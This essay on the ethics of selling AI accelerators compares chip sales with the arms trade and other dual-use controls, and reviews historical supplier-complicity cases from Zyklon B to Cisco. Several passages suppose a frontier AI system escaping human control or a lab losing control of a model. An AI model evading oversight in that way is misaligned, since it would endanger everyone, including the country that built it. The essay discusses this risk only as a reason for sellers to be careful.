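Amodei accused Nvidia and the government of arming a rival state. Critics of the labs complain instead that chip companies help firms in their own country build something that could kill everyone. Both may call Nvidia an arms dealer, but a person can accept one accusation and reject the other. Amodei, for example, evidently thinks it is fine to sell chips to Anthropic. Someone who wants to stop frontier AI everywhere might consider Nvidia's American sales worse than its Chinese ones because they are much larger.

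The objection to selling chips to China depends on who the buyer is. Patel's example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had just found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had kept it from the public so that others could repair the flaws first. Patel suggested that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, it could have used it for attacks. Each copy of a model needs chips to run on, and Patel argued that a million copies would be far more dangerous than a thousand.

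Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly mundane amount of compute, which China already has in abundance. He thinks the best protection is for American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for. He may be right that China could train such a model, but this doesn't answer the point about copies, because more chips would let China run more of them, however many chips it already has. When Patel asked him to acknowledge this downside of selling China more chips, Huang replied that not selling them would mean losing the world's second-largest market.

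Even a hostile state has some legitimate needs, though. *Arming the Outlaws* (Christensen, 2019) considers the argument that oppressive states may sometimes buy weapons because they too must fend off aggressors, which can benefit their citizens. Chinese hospitals and banks likewise need to protect their software from hackers. That is an argument for selling China some chips, but it does not show that the seller can confine them to defense.

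The complaint about supplying labs at home resembles Christensen's objection that nerve gas is wrong to sell even to a friend. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else, so selling chips only to allies would not help. The argument from self-defense is also much weaker here. A government can hardly say that its citizens need a technology for their safety if it is likely to kill them, unless falling behind another country would be even more dangerous. Some people believe it would be, and for them the two complaints are connected, because the threat from China is their reason for supplying the labs at home.

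Chips have many good uses, unlike nerve gas. A seller could accept everything the critics say about frontier AI and still sell accelerators to a weather service. If the critics are right, though, it should not supply the dangerous work, so it has to know which work is dangerous. Its position is much like that of a company selling equipment to a laboratory that experiments on deadly viruses. The laboratory means no harm and its research may be valuable, but an accident could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

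### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI chips differ from weapons most obviously in their purpose. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2022) calls weapons "other-affecting products" because people buy them to do something to others, or to threaten to, whereas they buy a pizza or a novel for what it does for them. An AI accelerator is designed to multiply numbers. The Arms Trade Treaty covers eight kinds of weapons, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and the parts to assemble them, but it doesn't cover accelerators.

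The fact that a product has many uses matters less when an order is very large. Most uses of accelerators are harmless, but when a frontier lab orders a hundred thousand of them, the seller knows roughly what they are for. Huang's comparison with electricity is weak for the same reason. A power company does not ask how households use their electricity, but it would probably notice if one customer wanted as much as a city.

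Arms buyers and chip buyers also have different intentions. A government that buys missiles wants to be able to hurt people, even if only in self-defense. An American lab wants to make a useful product, and any catastrophe would be an accident or the result of someone misusing the model. Chinese technology companies mostly want the same, but the worry is that their government will have other plans. Butts reported in *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears* that Huang has played down the fear that China's military will use Nvidia's chips, but no customer can promise what its government will do.

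The sellers' intentions are more alike. Christensen points out that many arms exporters merely foresee that their weapons may hurt innocent people. If rebels blew up a shipment just after delivery, the exporter's plan would still have succeeded, because the exporter only wanted the money. The same is true of an ordinary chip sale. It is less true when the chipmaker owns shares in the lab, because the chipmaker then profits from what the lab does with the chips.

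Government licensing makes the sales to China look much like arms exports. Nvidia can sell H200s there only to customers the US government has approved in advance, according to TechRadar. The government also receives a 25 percent cut, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). The cut gives it a financial reason to approve sales, in addition to the economic motives that the UN Working Group found behind bad decisions about weapons.

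An American lab, by contrast, can buy any number of chips in the United States without a license. The government has started to pay attention to the models instead. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and that Trump signed an order for the voluntary screening of new models before release. Huang responded that a government should be very specific about the risk before it sets export controls. That is reasonable, but labs can decline the screening, which happens after the chips have trained the model. Nobody has to make an assessment like the one in Article 7 before an American lab receives its chips, so more depends on the seller's judgment.

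Misuse of chips is also much harder to detect. Christensen recounts that when the Hong Kong police used tear gas on peaceful protesters in 2014, it soon came out that a British firm had supplied it. After a cyberattack, investigators would have no canister to examine, and even if they worked out which model the attackers had used, they might never learn whose chips had trained it. An inspector could count the accelerators in a data center but couldn't tell by looking at them what they were computing. A forbidden user in another country can also rent the chips over the internet, so the chips never have to leave the building.

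However, computing power can be easier to withdraw than weapons. Christensen compares a state that gives rebels weapons with one that provides air support. If the rebels start killing civilians, the second state can call back its jets, but the first can't call back its guns. He imagines future weapons that the supplier could remotely trigger to self-destruct. A cloud provider is like the state that sends jets because it can cut off access, while a chipmaker is like the one that sends guns.

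Arms dealers can also profit from an arms race, because a country that sees its neighbor buying weapons will want more of its own. Asked about a battle in Manchuria, Undershaft, the arms maker in Shaw's *Major Barbara*, says it doesn't concern him which side wins. AI labs likewise buy chips partly because their rivals do, and Nvidia sells to most of them. "We're racing as fast as we can," Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, speaking of the United States.

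A balance of weapons between two sides may keep the peace because each is afraid to attack the other. Cannons don't go off by themselves, as Cusins observes in *Major Barbara*, but the worry about frontier AI is that it might cause harm without anyone intending it. If so, a balance between labs would protect nobody, and each additional lab at the frontier would be another possible source of an accident. A chipmaker that keeps several labs level with one another could then do more harm than an arms dealer who does the same for two armies.

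### What chip sellers can learn from the arms trade

Companies that sell weapons have to be careful because their buyers may do serious harm, and companies that sell other products with the same risk have the same reason to be careful. The UN Working Group already counts dual-use goods as part of the arms sector, including cloud services that may be used with weapons.

The Working Group insists that arms companies make their own inquiries into how customers might use their products. Many companies answer that their government has approved the sale, but the Working Group says a company's responsibility to respect human rights doesn't depend on whether governments meet theirs. Global Rights Compliance (2025), a human rights organization, agrees that arms companies should not use export controls as an excuse. This seems right, because governments often approve bad sales, and it applies to Nvidia's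 licensed sales to China as much as to missile sales. Nvidia has no license for its sales in the American market, so it can't cite government approval for them.

A supplier that says someone else would have made the sale has to check this before selling. Christensen imagines an official who approves an arms deal with an oppressive regime without looking at the evidence. The evidence would have shown that the deal made no difference, because another supplier was ready to step in. Christensen thinks the official still seems to have acted wrongly. A chipmaker that defends a sale by saying that Huawei would have made it instead should therefore have checked, before shipping, whether Huawei had the chips.

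Chip sellers don't need to be as suspicious as rifle sellers, since most chip buyers don't want to harm anyone. It would be absurd to require an end-use certificate from a teenager buying a graphics card. But for a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, a few weeks of questions would cost little compared with the price, and there are few enough such buyers that a chipmaker could look into each one.

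A seller should also keep paying attention after delivery. The treaty only encourages governments to reconsider an approval when they learn something new, but chipmakers have a practical advantage over most arms exporters because a lab wants better chips almost every year, whereas a rifle works for decades. If Nvidia discovered that a customer had secretly resold its chips or used them recklessly, it couldn't get them back, but it could refuse the next order.

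Article 7 also suggests looking for ways to make a sale safer before turning it down. For instance, a chipmaker could ask a lab to let outsiders test its models. The chipmaker would have to check that the tests took place, because otherwise the lab's promise would provide no more assurance than an end-use certificate that nobody checks.

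## Does it matter that most uses of the chips are harmless?

Unlike missile makers, chip sellers can point out in their defense that most uses of their products are harmless. Hospitals use AI chips to read scans, and film studios use them to render visual effects. Even frontier labs use many of their chips to answer questions about homework and spreadsheets.

### The general-purpose defense

A seller could argue that it can't know how its chips will be used. A chip works for years, and its owner may rent it to strangers who may not have decided yet what to do with it. The seller could also argue that the benefits are large and go mostly to people who harm nobody. If every seller had to answer for the worst thing a customer did with an ordinary product, steelmakers, power companies and publishers of chemistry textbooks would all be guilty, and nobody could safely sell anything to a stranger.

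Philosophers who write about helping wrongdoers take this last point seriously. Oderberg (2017), in *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, argues that moral rules must allow some acts with bad side effects, because otherwise "most human activity would grind to a halt". The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* gives the example of a bus driver who can foresee that some passengers are on their way to do evil. Few people would want the driver to question every passenger.

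Thomas Aquinas defended sellers of this kind in the thirteenth century. In *Whether the adornment of women is devoid of mortal sin?*, a passage of the *Summa Theologica*, he compared people who make finery with other craftsmen. He thought that people who make idols sin, because nobody can use an idol without sinning, but that people who make swords and arrows do not, because these can be used well or badly. If people mostly use a product for evil, he thought, making it is still lawful in itself, but the government should stamp out the trade.

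Accelerators pass this test easily. But the test depends only on how often people misuse a product, not on how much damage the worst misuse does. That omission mattered less for swords, because the damage someone could do with one was limited.

### Double effect and cooperation in wrongdoing

The doctrine of double effect is a principle for judging acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers who will kill the same number of civilians. One attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The other kills civilians to break the enemy's will. Under the doctrine, only the first attack is permissible, because the second uses the deaths as a means.

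Traditional versions of the doctrine of double effect set four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must not intend the bad effect. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The good effect must be important enough to justify allowing the bad one, a requirement called proportionality.

An ordinary chip sale meets the first three conditions even if the seller knows that some buyers will do harm. Selling a chip is neutral in itself, the seller doesn't want the harm, and the seller gets paid whether or not the harm happens. Oderberg gives an example that fails the third condition. Tom gives Vincent money for a boat to use for human trafficking, and Vincent will repay him double from the proceeds. Tom disapproves of the trafficking, but his profit comes from it. A chipmaker would be in Tom's position if its payment depended on the customer's wrongdoing.

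Proportionality is the hard condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that not intending a harm is never enough to excuse it. A doctor can't justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that the death was only a side effect.

Theologians distinguish between two ways of helping someone do wrong. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian quoted in Barrera's *Market Complicity and Christian Ethics*, defined cooperation as formal if the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad will, and material if the helper contributes to the act without intending the wrong. Formal cooperation is always wrong, and Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) adds that double effect can't justify it, because the helper's act is already bad. Material cooperation is permissible if the act is harmless in itself and the helper has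 a good enough reason.

A seller who knows only that some buyers will do harm is a material cooperator, which is a much less serious charge. Watt (2021), in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, says material cooperation is common and often justified, but "by no means always".

Oderberg holds that a supplier needs a better reason for helping when its help is causally close to the wrongdoing or essential to it. Cloud providers therefore need a better reason because their help is causally close, and ASML needs one because its help is essential.

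Theologians devised these rules with individual helpers in mind, and scholars disagree about whether they suit markets. Farrell (2019), in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, defends them against Barrera, who thinks they fit badly when countless small transactions add up to a harm that nobody organized. This problem is less serious for frontier AI, where a few sellers supply a few very large buyers.

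The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five things that matter to proportionality in the Catholic tradition: how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. The share of harmless uses isn't on the list, though it has some bearing on how certain the bad effect is. The encyclopedia also cites the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argues that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce that harm.

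That last requirement makes the general-purpose defense much weaker. The good a hospital does with its chips is a reason to sell to the hospital, but not to a dangerous buyer whom a simple check would have exposed, because the seller could have refused that buyer and still supplied the hospital. The defense works best where nobody can tell harmless buyers from dangerous ones, or where telling them apart wouldn't be worthwhile.

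### One dangerous buyer in 10,000

Suppose a company makes 10,000 sales. All but one of the buyers do only good, and the exception causes $1 trillion of damage. These figures are invented. The expected harm of a sale is the probability of the damage multiplied by its size:

(1 / 10,000) × $1 trillion = $100 million

If each of the harmless sales benefits the world by $1 million, together they are worth just under $10 billion, or about 1 percent of the damage. The world would therefore have been far better off if the company had sold nothing, even though 99.99 percent of the buyers are harmless.

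Now suppose that one in 10,000 cans of spray paint goes to a vandal who does $10,000 of damage. The share of harmless buyers is the same, but the expected harm is $1 a can. Hardly anyone would ask a paint shop to investigate its customers to prevent so little harm.

The chip company might be able to keep selling if it investigated its buyers. Say an investigation costs $100,000 and catches the dangerous buyer 999 times in 1,000. The expected harm of a sale falls to $100,000, and after paying for the investigation the world still gains about $800,000. But if the investigation catches the dangerous buyer only half the time, $50 million of expected harm remains and the company should stop selling. A seller that relies on vetting therefore needs to know how well its vetting works.

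### Is the probability just a guess?

A seller could object that the one-in-10,000 figure is made up, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. If the true chance were one in a billion, the expected harm would be only $1,000 a sale, so a critic can get almost any answer by choosing the number. A critic could also justify forbidding any trade by imagining a disaster large enough to make the expected harm high even at a tiny probability. The seller can also tell a hopeful story, in which one buyer in 10,000 uses the chips to stop a pandemic that would have cost $1 trillion.

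Some thinkers would ignore very small chances. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as impossible. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within a day, and that such men don't worry about it.

One problem with this rule is that small risks add up, as in Smith's example of the poisoned river. A company that made 10,000 sales, each with a risk just under Buffon's limit, could dismiss every risk and still be more likely than not to make a sale that leads to a catastrophe.

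A seller also doesn't need an exact probability to decide on a precaution. A check that costs $10,000 and stops a dangerous buyer half the time is worth making if the chance of $1 trillion in damage is above one in 50 million. The seller may not know whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in a million, but the check is worthwhile either way. Skipping it makes sense only if the seller is confident that the chance is below one in 50 million, and that confidence would be a guess too. A decent check would still let through the buyer who might stop a pandemic.

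The objection is much stronger against refusing to sell at all, because a refusal turns away good buyers along with bad ones. It also applies mainly to unknown customers. The probabilities people discuss for frontier labs are not tiny; Aaronson and Häggström, for example, both use whole percentages. Those estimates are also uncertain, but nobody can dismiss them as too small to consider.

### Chemicals, fertilizer and DNA

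Other industries have long sold dual-use goods. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among more than 40 governments to control materials for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq made chemical weapons with ingredients bought through ordinary trade. Many of these ingredients, or precursors, also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes as well as mustard gas.

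The members agree on a list of precursors, and each licenses exports under its own laws. They also control unlisted chemicals if the exporter knows, or its government has warned it, that the buyer wants them for weapons. The EU's version of the list exempts consumer goods in retail packaging. If one member has refused a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This makes it harder for an exporter to argue that somebody else would sell anyway.

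Ammonium nitrate is a common fertilizer, and it was also the main ingredient of the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Since 2021 an EU regulation has barred the general public from buying it in concentrated form, though farmers still can. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who can't plausibly explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or insists on paying a large sum in cash. In the United States, Congress ordered a registration system for buyers and sellers in 2007, but more than a decade later the government still hadn't finished the rules.

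The newest controls apply to companies that make DNA to order. Most of their customers are doing ordinary biology, but in 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, and some companies began to worry about what they might be asked to make. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how private organizations then developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. US guidance in 2010 recommended looking for stretches of at least 200 base pairs (the letters of DNA) unique to certain regulated germs and toxins. A later revision extended this to any sequence that helps cause disease or poisoning, according to ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

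On November 5, 2026, the White House made much of this a requirement for scientists with federal funding, who must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the details. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (letters), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and go without it for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

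The policy has some large gaps. It exempts privately funded buyers, and NTI notes that suppliers who serve only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who worries that someone could get around the 50-letter limit by ordering many short pieces from different companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the policy covers only new machines and that there are other ways to alter DNA. A bill in Congress would make every seller screen its orders and look for split ones, according to a summary by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

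Biosecurity experts still support screening despite these limits. GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* argues that good records would let investigators trace a threat that screening missed, and that knowing this deters misuse. Many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, and major American ones have endorsed a law covering the whole market. They have a commercial reason to want one, since they now compete with firms that don't pay for screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while DNA stays cheap and easy to get for legitimate buyers.

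### What should make a seller more careful?

Sellers in these industries don't treat every customer as a suspect. They consider the quantity, the buyer, and how closely the product fits a harmful purpose. How much each matters depends on the product. A single small order of DNA can be dangerous, so quantity matters less than the sequence. Bags of the same fertilizer are all alike, so a seller has to look at the size of the order and who is buying.

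In this respect accelerators are more like fertilizer. One H200 is the same as another, so Nvidia has no dangerous sequence to look for. It can connect an order to a particular use only through the circumstances, such as how many chips the buyer wants to link together, which building they will go in and whom they are for.

A retail graphics card is a very general-purpose product. Its buyer probably wants to play games, and one card would contribute almost nothing to a frontier model. An order for 5,000 cards from an unknown company is less likely to be for gaming and could contribute far more. Nvidia can distinguish between uses when it chooses to, as it did in 2017 when it changed the license for its consumer cards' software to forbid most uses in data centers.

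A rented cloud server can be almost as general-purpose as the card or much less so, depending on the rental. One customer might rent a server for an afternoon to sort photographs, while another rents 10,000 for three months. The second is probably training a large model, and the provider can ask about it without bothering the first. A customer could try to avoid notice by dividing the training among several providers, like Esvelt's buyer of short DNA pieces, but this would make it slower and more difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Spreading copies of a finished model across many providers is much easier, and a criminal might need only a few copies. Quantity is therefore a better warning of frontier training than of misuse of an existing model, so to catch misuse the provider has to rely more on knowing who the customer is.

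A campus dedicated to one lab is general-purpose only in the sense that its chips could do something else. The supplier knows the buyer, the quantity and the main use before construction starts. The vast majority of its customers may still be harmless, but counting customers reveals little about where the chips go. If a company sells one card each to a million gamers and a million accelerators to one lab, more than 99.9999 percent of its customers are gamers, but half of its chips are at the lab.

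The lab will use some of those chips to serve the public and others to train its next model, and the difference matters morally. Pruss, in *Cooperation, also with evildoers*, thinks helping with the harmful parts of a wrongdoer's plan is worse than helping with the harmless ones, though he sees some objection to both. If training the next model is the dangerous part, a supplier might prefer to provide only the chips that answer customers' questions. But the lab can usually move chips from one job to the other, so the supplier would need an enforceable agreement about how they are used.

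The supplier might also say that the models themselves are general-purpose and that most people use them harmlessly. That is a fair reply to someone worried about criminals misusing a chatbot, but not to critics who fear that the lab will lose control of a model, because that danger comes from building the model, whatever customers intend. To answer these critics, the supplier would have to argue that the lab's work is safe enough, or valuable enough, to justify the risk.

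## How have earlier suppliers been judged for their customers' wrongs?

Some earlier suppliers went on trial for what their customers did, others faced lawsuits or protests, and many faced none of these. Most of the famous cases involve deliberate atrocities, which AI labs do not plan. But the suppliers made excuses that chip and cloud companies also make: the product had good uses, the government allowed the sale, or somebody else would have made it. Court decisions are also an unreliable guide to whether a supplier did wrong, because judges have dismissed several of these cases for reasons unrelated to the supplier's conduct.

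### The Zyklon B trial

Zyklon B was a pesticide that released prussic acid, a deadly gas. Bruno Tesch's Hamburg firm, Tesch and Stabenow, used it to rid buildings of lice and other vermin. The firm had the exclusive right to sell Zyklon B east of the river Elbe, but didn't manufacture it. The firm's customers included the SS, which ran the concentration camps and used Zyklon B to murder most of the roughly 1.1 million people who died at Auschwitz.

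In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. They were charged with supplying the gas while knowing that the SS would kill prisoners with it, according to *The Zyklon B Case*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's account of the trial.

A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a business trip. According to Sehm, army leaders had told Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic. Sehm said Tesch had suggested gassing people in closed rooms, as he did with vermin, and had offered to train SS men to do it. Sehm made notes but burned them the next day on a friend's advice. One secretary remembered reading that Zyklon B could kill people. Another said Tesch had told her it was being used that way and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied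 all of it, and insisted in a statement held by The National Archives in Britain that nobody had ever told him.

The prosecution also pointed to the size of the orders. By early 1944 Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons of gas a month. Weinbacher's lawyer replied that killing insects takes far more gas than killing people, so the amount used for murder would not have stood out in the total. He was right about insects, and his point suggests that the size of an order may not reveal misuse.

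No direct evidence showed that Weinbacher knew of the killings, but he ran the firm for about 200 days a year while Tesch traveled, and he earned a commission on its profits. The court's legal adviser said that the case against him rested on the "general atmosphere and conditions of the firm". The court convicted both men and sentenced them to death. The evidence against Weinbacher seems weak grounds for hanging him, though it is hard to believe that he knew nothing.

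Drosihn's case depended on whether he had any power over the gas deliveries. The adviser told the court that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent them, he was not guilty, whatever he knew about the gas. The court acquitted him. By his own account, he had seen things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity and had told Tesch about them. Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), an educational project about one of those camps, adds that he had taught courses for the SS, although he denied this at the trial, and that he later returned to the firm as a partner. His acquittal seems legally right, but a decent person who had seen what he saw would have looked for other work.

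Familiar excuses did not save Tesch or Weinbacher. Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying something with legitimate uses could not be a war crime, even if the supplier knew of the harmful ones. After the verdict, he added that the SS would have achieved its aims without Tesch. Weinbacher's lawyer said that the SS would have handed his client to the Gestapo if he had refused.

What these men knew distinguished them from some others who profited from the same gas. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, contrasted the Hamburg verdict with the trial of directors of IG Farben, a chemical company that part-owned the firm controlling Zyklon B. The tribunal acquitted the directors of the charge about the gas because prosecutors had not shown that they knew what the SS was doing with it.

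### Van Anraat and Iraq's mustard gas

Frans van Anraat was a Dutch trader who sold Iraq thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can also be made into mustard gas. He bought it in the United States and Japan and sold it through companies in several countries. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) quotes a Dutch appeal judgment's finding of twenty shipments between 1985 and early 1988, totaling more than 1,100 tons. Iraq turned the chemical into mustard gas and used it against Iranians and against Kurds in northern Iraq.

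Van Anraat didn't adapt the product at all, so the case depended on what he knew. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the appeal judges found that he knew his chemical went into mustard gas and that Iraq, the buyer, was fighting a long war in which it had already used such gas. He therefore knew that Iraq would use it again in the ordinary course of events, which made him an accomplice to war crimes. He was not an accomplice to genocide, because the evidence did not show that he knew Iraq's leaders meant to destroy the Kurds as a group, or even that he had knowingly accepted a reasonable chance that they did.

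According to the newspaper Dawn, the presiding judge at the first trial in 2005 said that van Anraat could not escape blame by arguing that the attacks would have happened without him. The appeal judges agreed that an accomplice's help need not be indispensable, as long as it makes the crime easier. They still thought it important that he had been Iraq's only source of the chemical after 1984. Other suppliers had pulled out under international pressure, so Iraq's gas attacks depended on his supply.

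Van Anraat sold when other suppliers refused, and their refusals made his contribution essential. He was the "somebody else" who, suppliers often say, will sell if they don't. A company that takes on a customer its competitors have turned away for good reason is in a similar position, and their refusals are in effect a warning from the people who know the trade best.

The judges assumed that van Anraat had acted purely for money and had no sympathy with Iraq's aims, but they didn't treat this as an excuse and sentenced him to 17 years in prison. The Dutch Supreme Court later cut the sentence by six months because the case had taken so long. It also upheld the finding that he had acted intentionally, citing his continued role as sole supplier after the attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons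 supplier* (2009). But the appeal court's dates show that his deliveries had nearly ended by then, so the gas attacks earlier in the war are better evidence that he knew what he was doing.

The appeal judges also warned other traders that if they sell weapons or the raw materials for them without exercising "increased vigilance", they may find themselves involved in the gravest crimes. The warning goes beyond what was necessary to convict van Anraat, since he had not merely been careless.

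### Topf and Sons

J. A. Topf and Sons, a family firm in the German city of Erfurt, made brewing equipment and crematorium ovens. From 1939 it sold ovens to concentration camps, including Buchenwald and Auschwitz. An oven in a city crematorium burned one body at a time so that relatives would receive the right ashes. Topf's engineer Kurt Prüfer designed camp ovens with several chambers that burned many bodies quickly and cheaply. His colleague Karl Schultze designed ventilation for the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau. A third engineer, Fritz Sander, invented a furnace for burning bodies continuously and applied for a patent in 1942, though the firm never built it.

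Topf's ovens didn't kill anyone, but the SS would have struggled to murder so many people in one place without a way of disposing of the bodies. Prüfer later told Soviet interrogators that he had known since the spring of 1943 that the SS was killing innocent people in the gas chambers. His statement should be treated with caution because he made it in a Soviet prison. But Topf's staff had worked inside the buildings and corresponded with the SS about their ventilation, so they could hardly have thought they were equipping an ordinary mortuary.

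Historians have found no sign that the SS forced Topf to take the work, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. The firm could have turned it down and survived. Its engineers seem to have enjoyed the technical problem, and Prüfer earned commission.

The legal outcome was haphazard. Ludwig Topf, who owned the firm with his brother Ernst-Wolfgang, killed himself in May 1945. Ernst-Wolfgang moved to West Germany, started a new furnace business and was never convicted. Soviet authorities sentenced Prüfer, Schultze and a production manager to 25 years without anything like a fair trial. Sander had died in custody. Hardly anyone today would call Ernst-Wolfgang innocent, and the city of Erfurt has a museum on the old factory site about the firm's crimes.

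### IBM's punched cards

IBM owned about 90 percent of Dehomag, a German company that leased out machines for sorting and counting punched cards. The Nazi government used the machines for its censuses, including the 1939 census, which asked everyone how many of their grandparents were Jewish. Government offices, railways and the army also had the machines, and the SS used some to manage slave labor in the camps.

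Dehomag's staff helped customers design punch cards for their own purposes. The company also owned the machines, serviced them and kept selling cards for them. This made it more like a cloud provider than a gunmaker, because it had a reason to visit its customers and could withdraw its help.

The journalist Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that IBM's punch-card machines helped the Nazis to identify and deport Jews, and that the company's head office knew enough that it should have stopped supplying them. IBM's chief executive, Thomas Watson, accepted a medal from Hitler's government in 1937 and returned it in 1940. Critics reply that Black exaggerates what the machines contributed, since officials could find most Jews through local registers and other paper records. IBM says it lost control of its German subsidiary during the war.

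No court has settled the dispute over IBM's work for Nazi Germany. Lawyers for Holocaust survivors sued IBM in the United States in 2001 but withdrew within months, because the case threatened to delay payments from a German compensation fund. In 2006 Switzerland's highest court rejected a Roma organization's claim because it was filed too late. On the evidence so far, IBM is easier to blame for helping a government that was openly persecuting Jews in the 1930s than for helping with the murders that followed. Newspapers reported the persecution at the time, but the company could plausibly say it hadn't foreseen the murders.

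IBM faced a similar accusation over apartheid South Africa. According to the Ninth Circuit's account, the plaintiffs alleged that IBM had supplied computers and specially designed software for the identity documents used to strip Black South Africans of their citizenship. A trial judge let the case proceed in 2009, but an appeals court rejected it in 2015.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party began a violent campaign against Falun Gong, a spiritual movement with tens of millions of followers. Members sued Cisco, an American maker of computer networking equipment, in California in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had helped build the Golden Shield, a surveillance system, and that Chinese police had used it to find them before torturing them.

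According to the complaint, Cisco did more than sell its usual products. Its engineers allegedly built and regularly updated a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity that revealed a Falun Gong believer. They allegedly also linked databases so that police anywhere in China could look up a person's family, contacts and past interrogations, and they trained the officers. The plaintiffs said China could not build such a system by itself at the time.

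They also alleged that Cisco knew what the system was for. Cisco's marketing materials allegedly used *douzheng*, the Party's word for a violent campaign against its enemies. The US State Department had reported the torture every year since 1999, and shareholders proposed human rights resolutions at seven annual meetings between 2002 and 2010. Cisco denies that it customized its products for repression.

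Some of the evidence comes from outside the lawsuit. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, reports that the Associated Press has reviewed a 2008 Cisco presentation claiming that the company's products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. Other presentations called the material a "threat". These presentations suggest that at least some of Cisco's staff knew whom the customer was targeting.

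In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed the case against Cisco to continue. Cisco argued that the police could have used its tools lawfully. The judges answered that the Zyklon B defendants had also sold a legal product, and that the practical effect of the help is what matters. Cisco also pointed out that American export rules required no license for network equipment. The judges did not treat this as permission, because the lack of a license requirement doesn't excuse a seller from other laws.

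Courts also had to decide how much an accomplice must know or want. Two other American appeals courts had required that the supplier want to help the crime. The Ninth Circuit held that it is enough to know that one's help will assist a crime, or to be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that it will. If suppliers had to want to help the crime, nearly all of those who sell purely for money, including van Anraat, would escape liability.

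The U.S. Supreme Court ended the case on June 23, 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Six of the nine justices held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law on which the plaintiffs mainly relied. They said that creating such rights was a job for Congress and that such cases could interfere with foreign policy. The Court also ruled, with one justice dissenting, that a 1991 law allowing torture victims to sue does not cover people who only aided the torture.

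Cisco won, but the decision leaves open whether it did what the plaintiffs say. The courts assumed the allegations were true in order to decide whether the case could proceed, and it never came to trial. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that everyone agreed Cisco would have violated international law if the plaintiffs could prove their claims. The company's lawyers had not disputed this before the Court. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had supported the plaintiffs, complains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the ruling prevents any effective examination of the facts under federal law, and he is surely right.

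### Dow and napalm

Dow Chemical began making napalm for the American military in 1965. Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to skin as it burns. American aircraft dropped it in Vietnam, where it killed and maimed many civilians as well as soldiers. Dow followed a military formula that included polystyrene, one of the company's ordinary plastics. The contract was worth less than 1 percent of Dow's sales.

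Dow soon couldn't claim ignorance of what its napalm did, because magazines printed photographs of burned children and students protested against its recruiters at universities across the country. At the University of Wisconsin in October 1967, police with clubs broke up a sit-in, and dozens of people went to hospital. Dow answered that it was a supplier and did not make military policy. Its customer was an elected government, and its executives believed napalm was saving American soldiers' lives.

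No court tried Dow for making napalm, and a prosecution would have had little chance. Using napalm on soldiers wasn't a crime, and a treaty restricting its use near civilians came only in 1980. In 1968 a group of doctors who owned Dow shares asked the company to stop selling napalm unless buyers gave reasonable assurances that they would not use it on people. Dow refused to put the proposal to a shareholder vote until the doctors won in an appeals court, and then fewer than 3 percent of the votes supported it.

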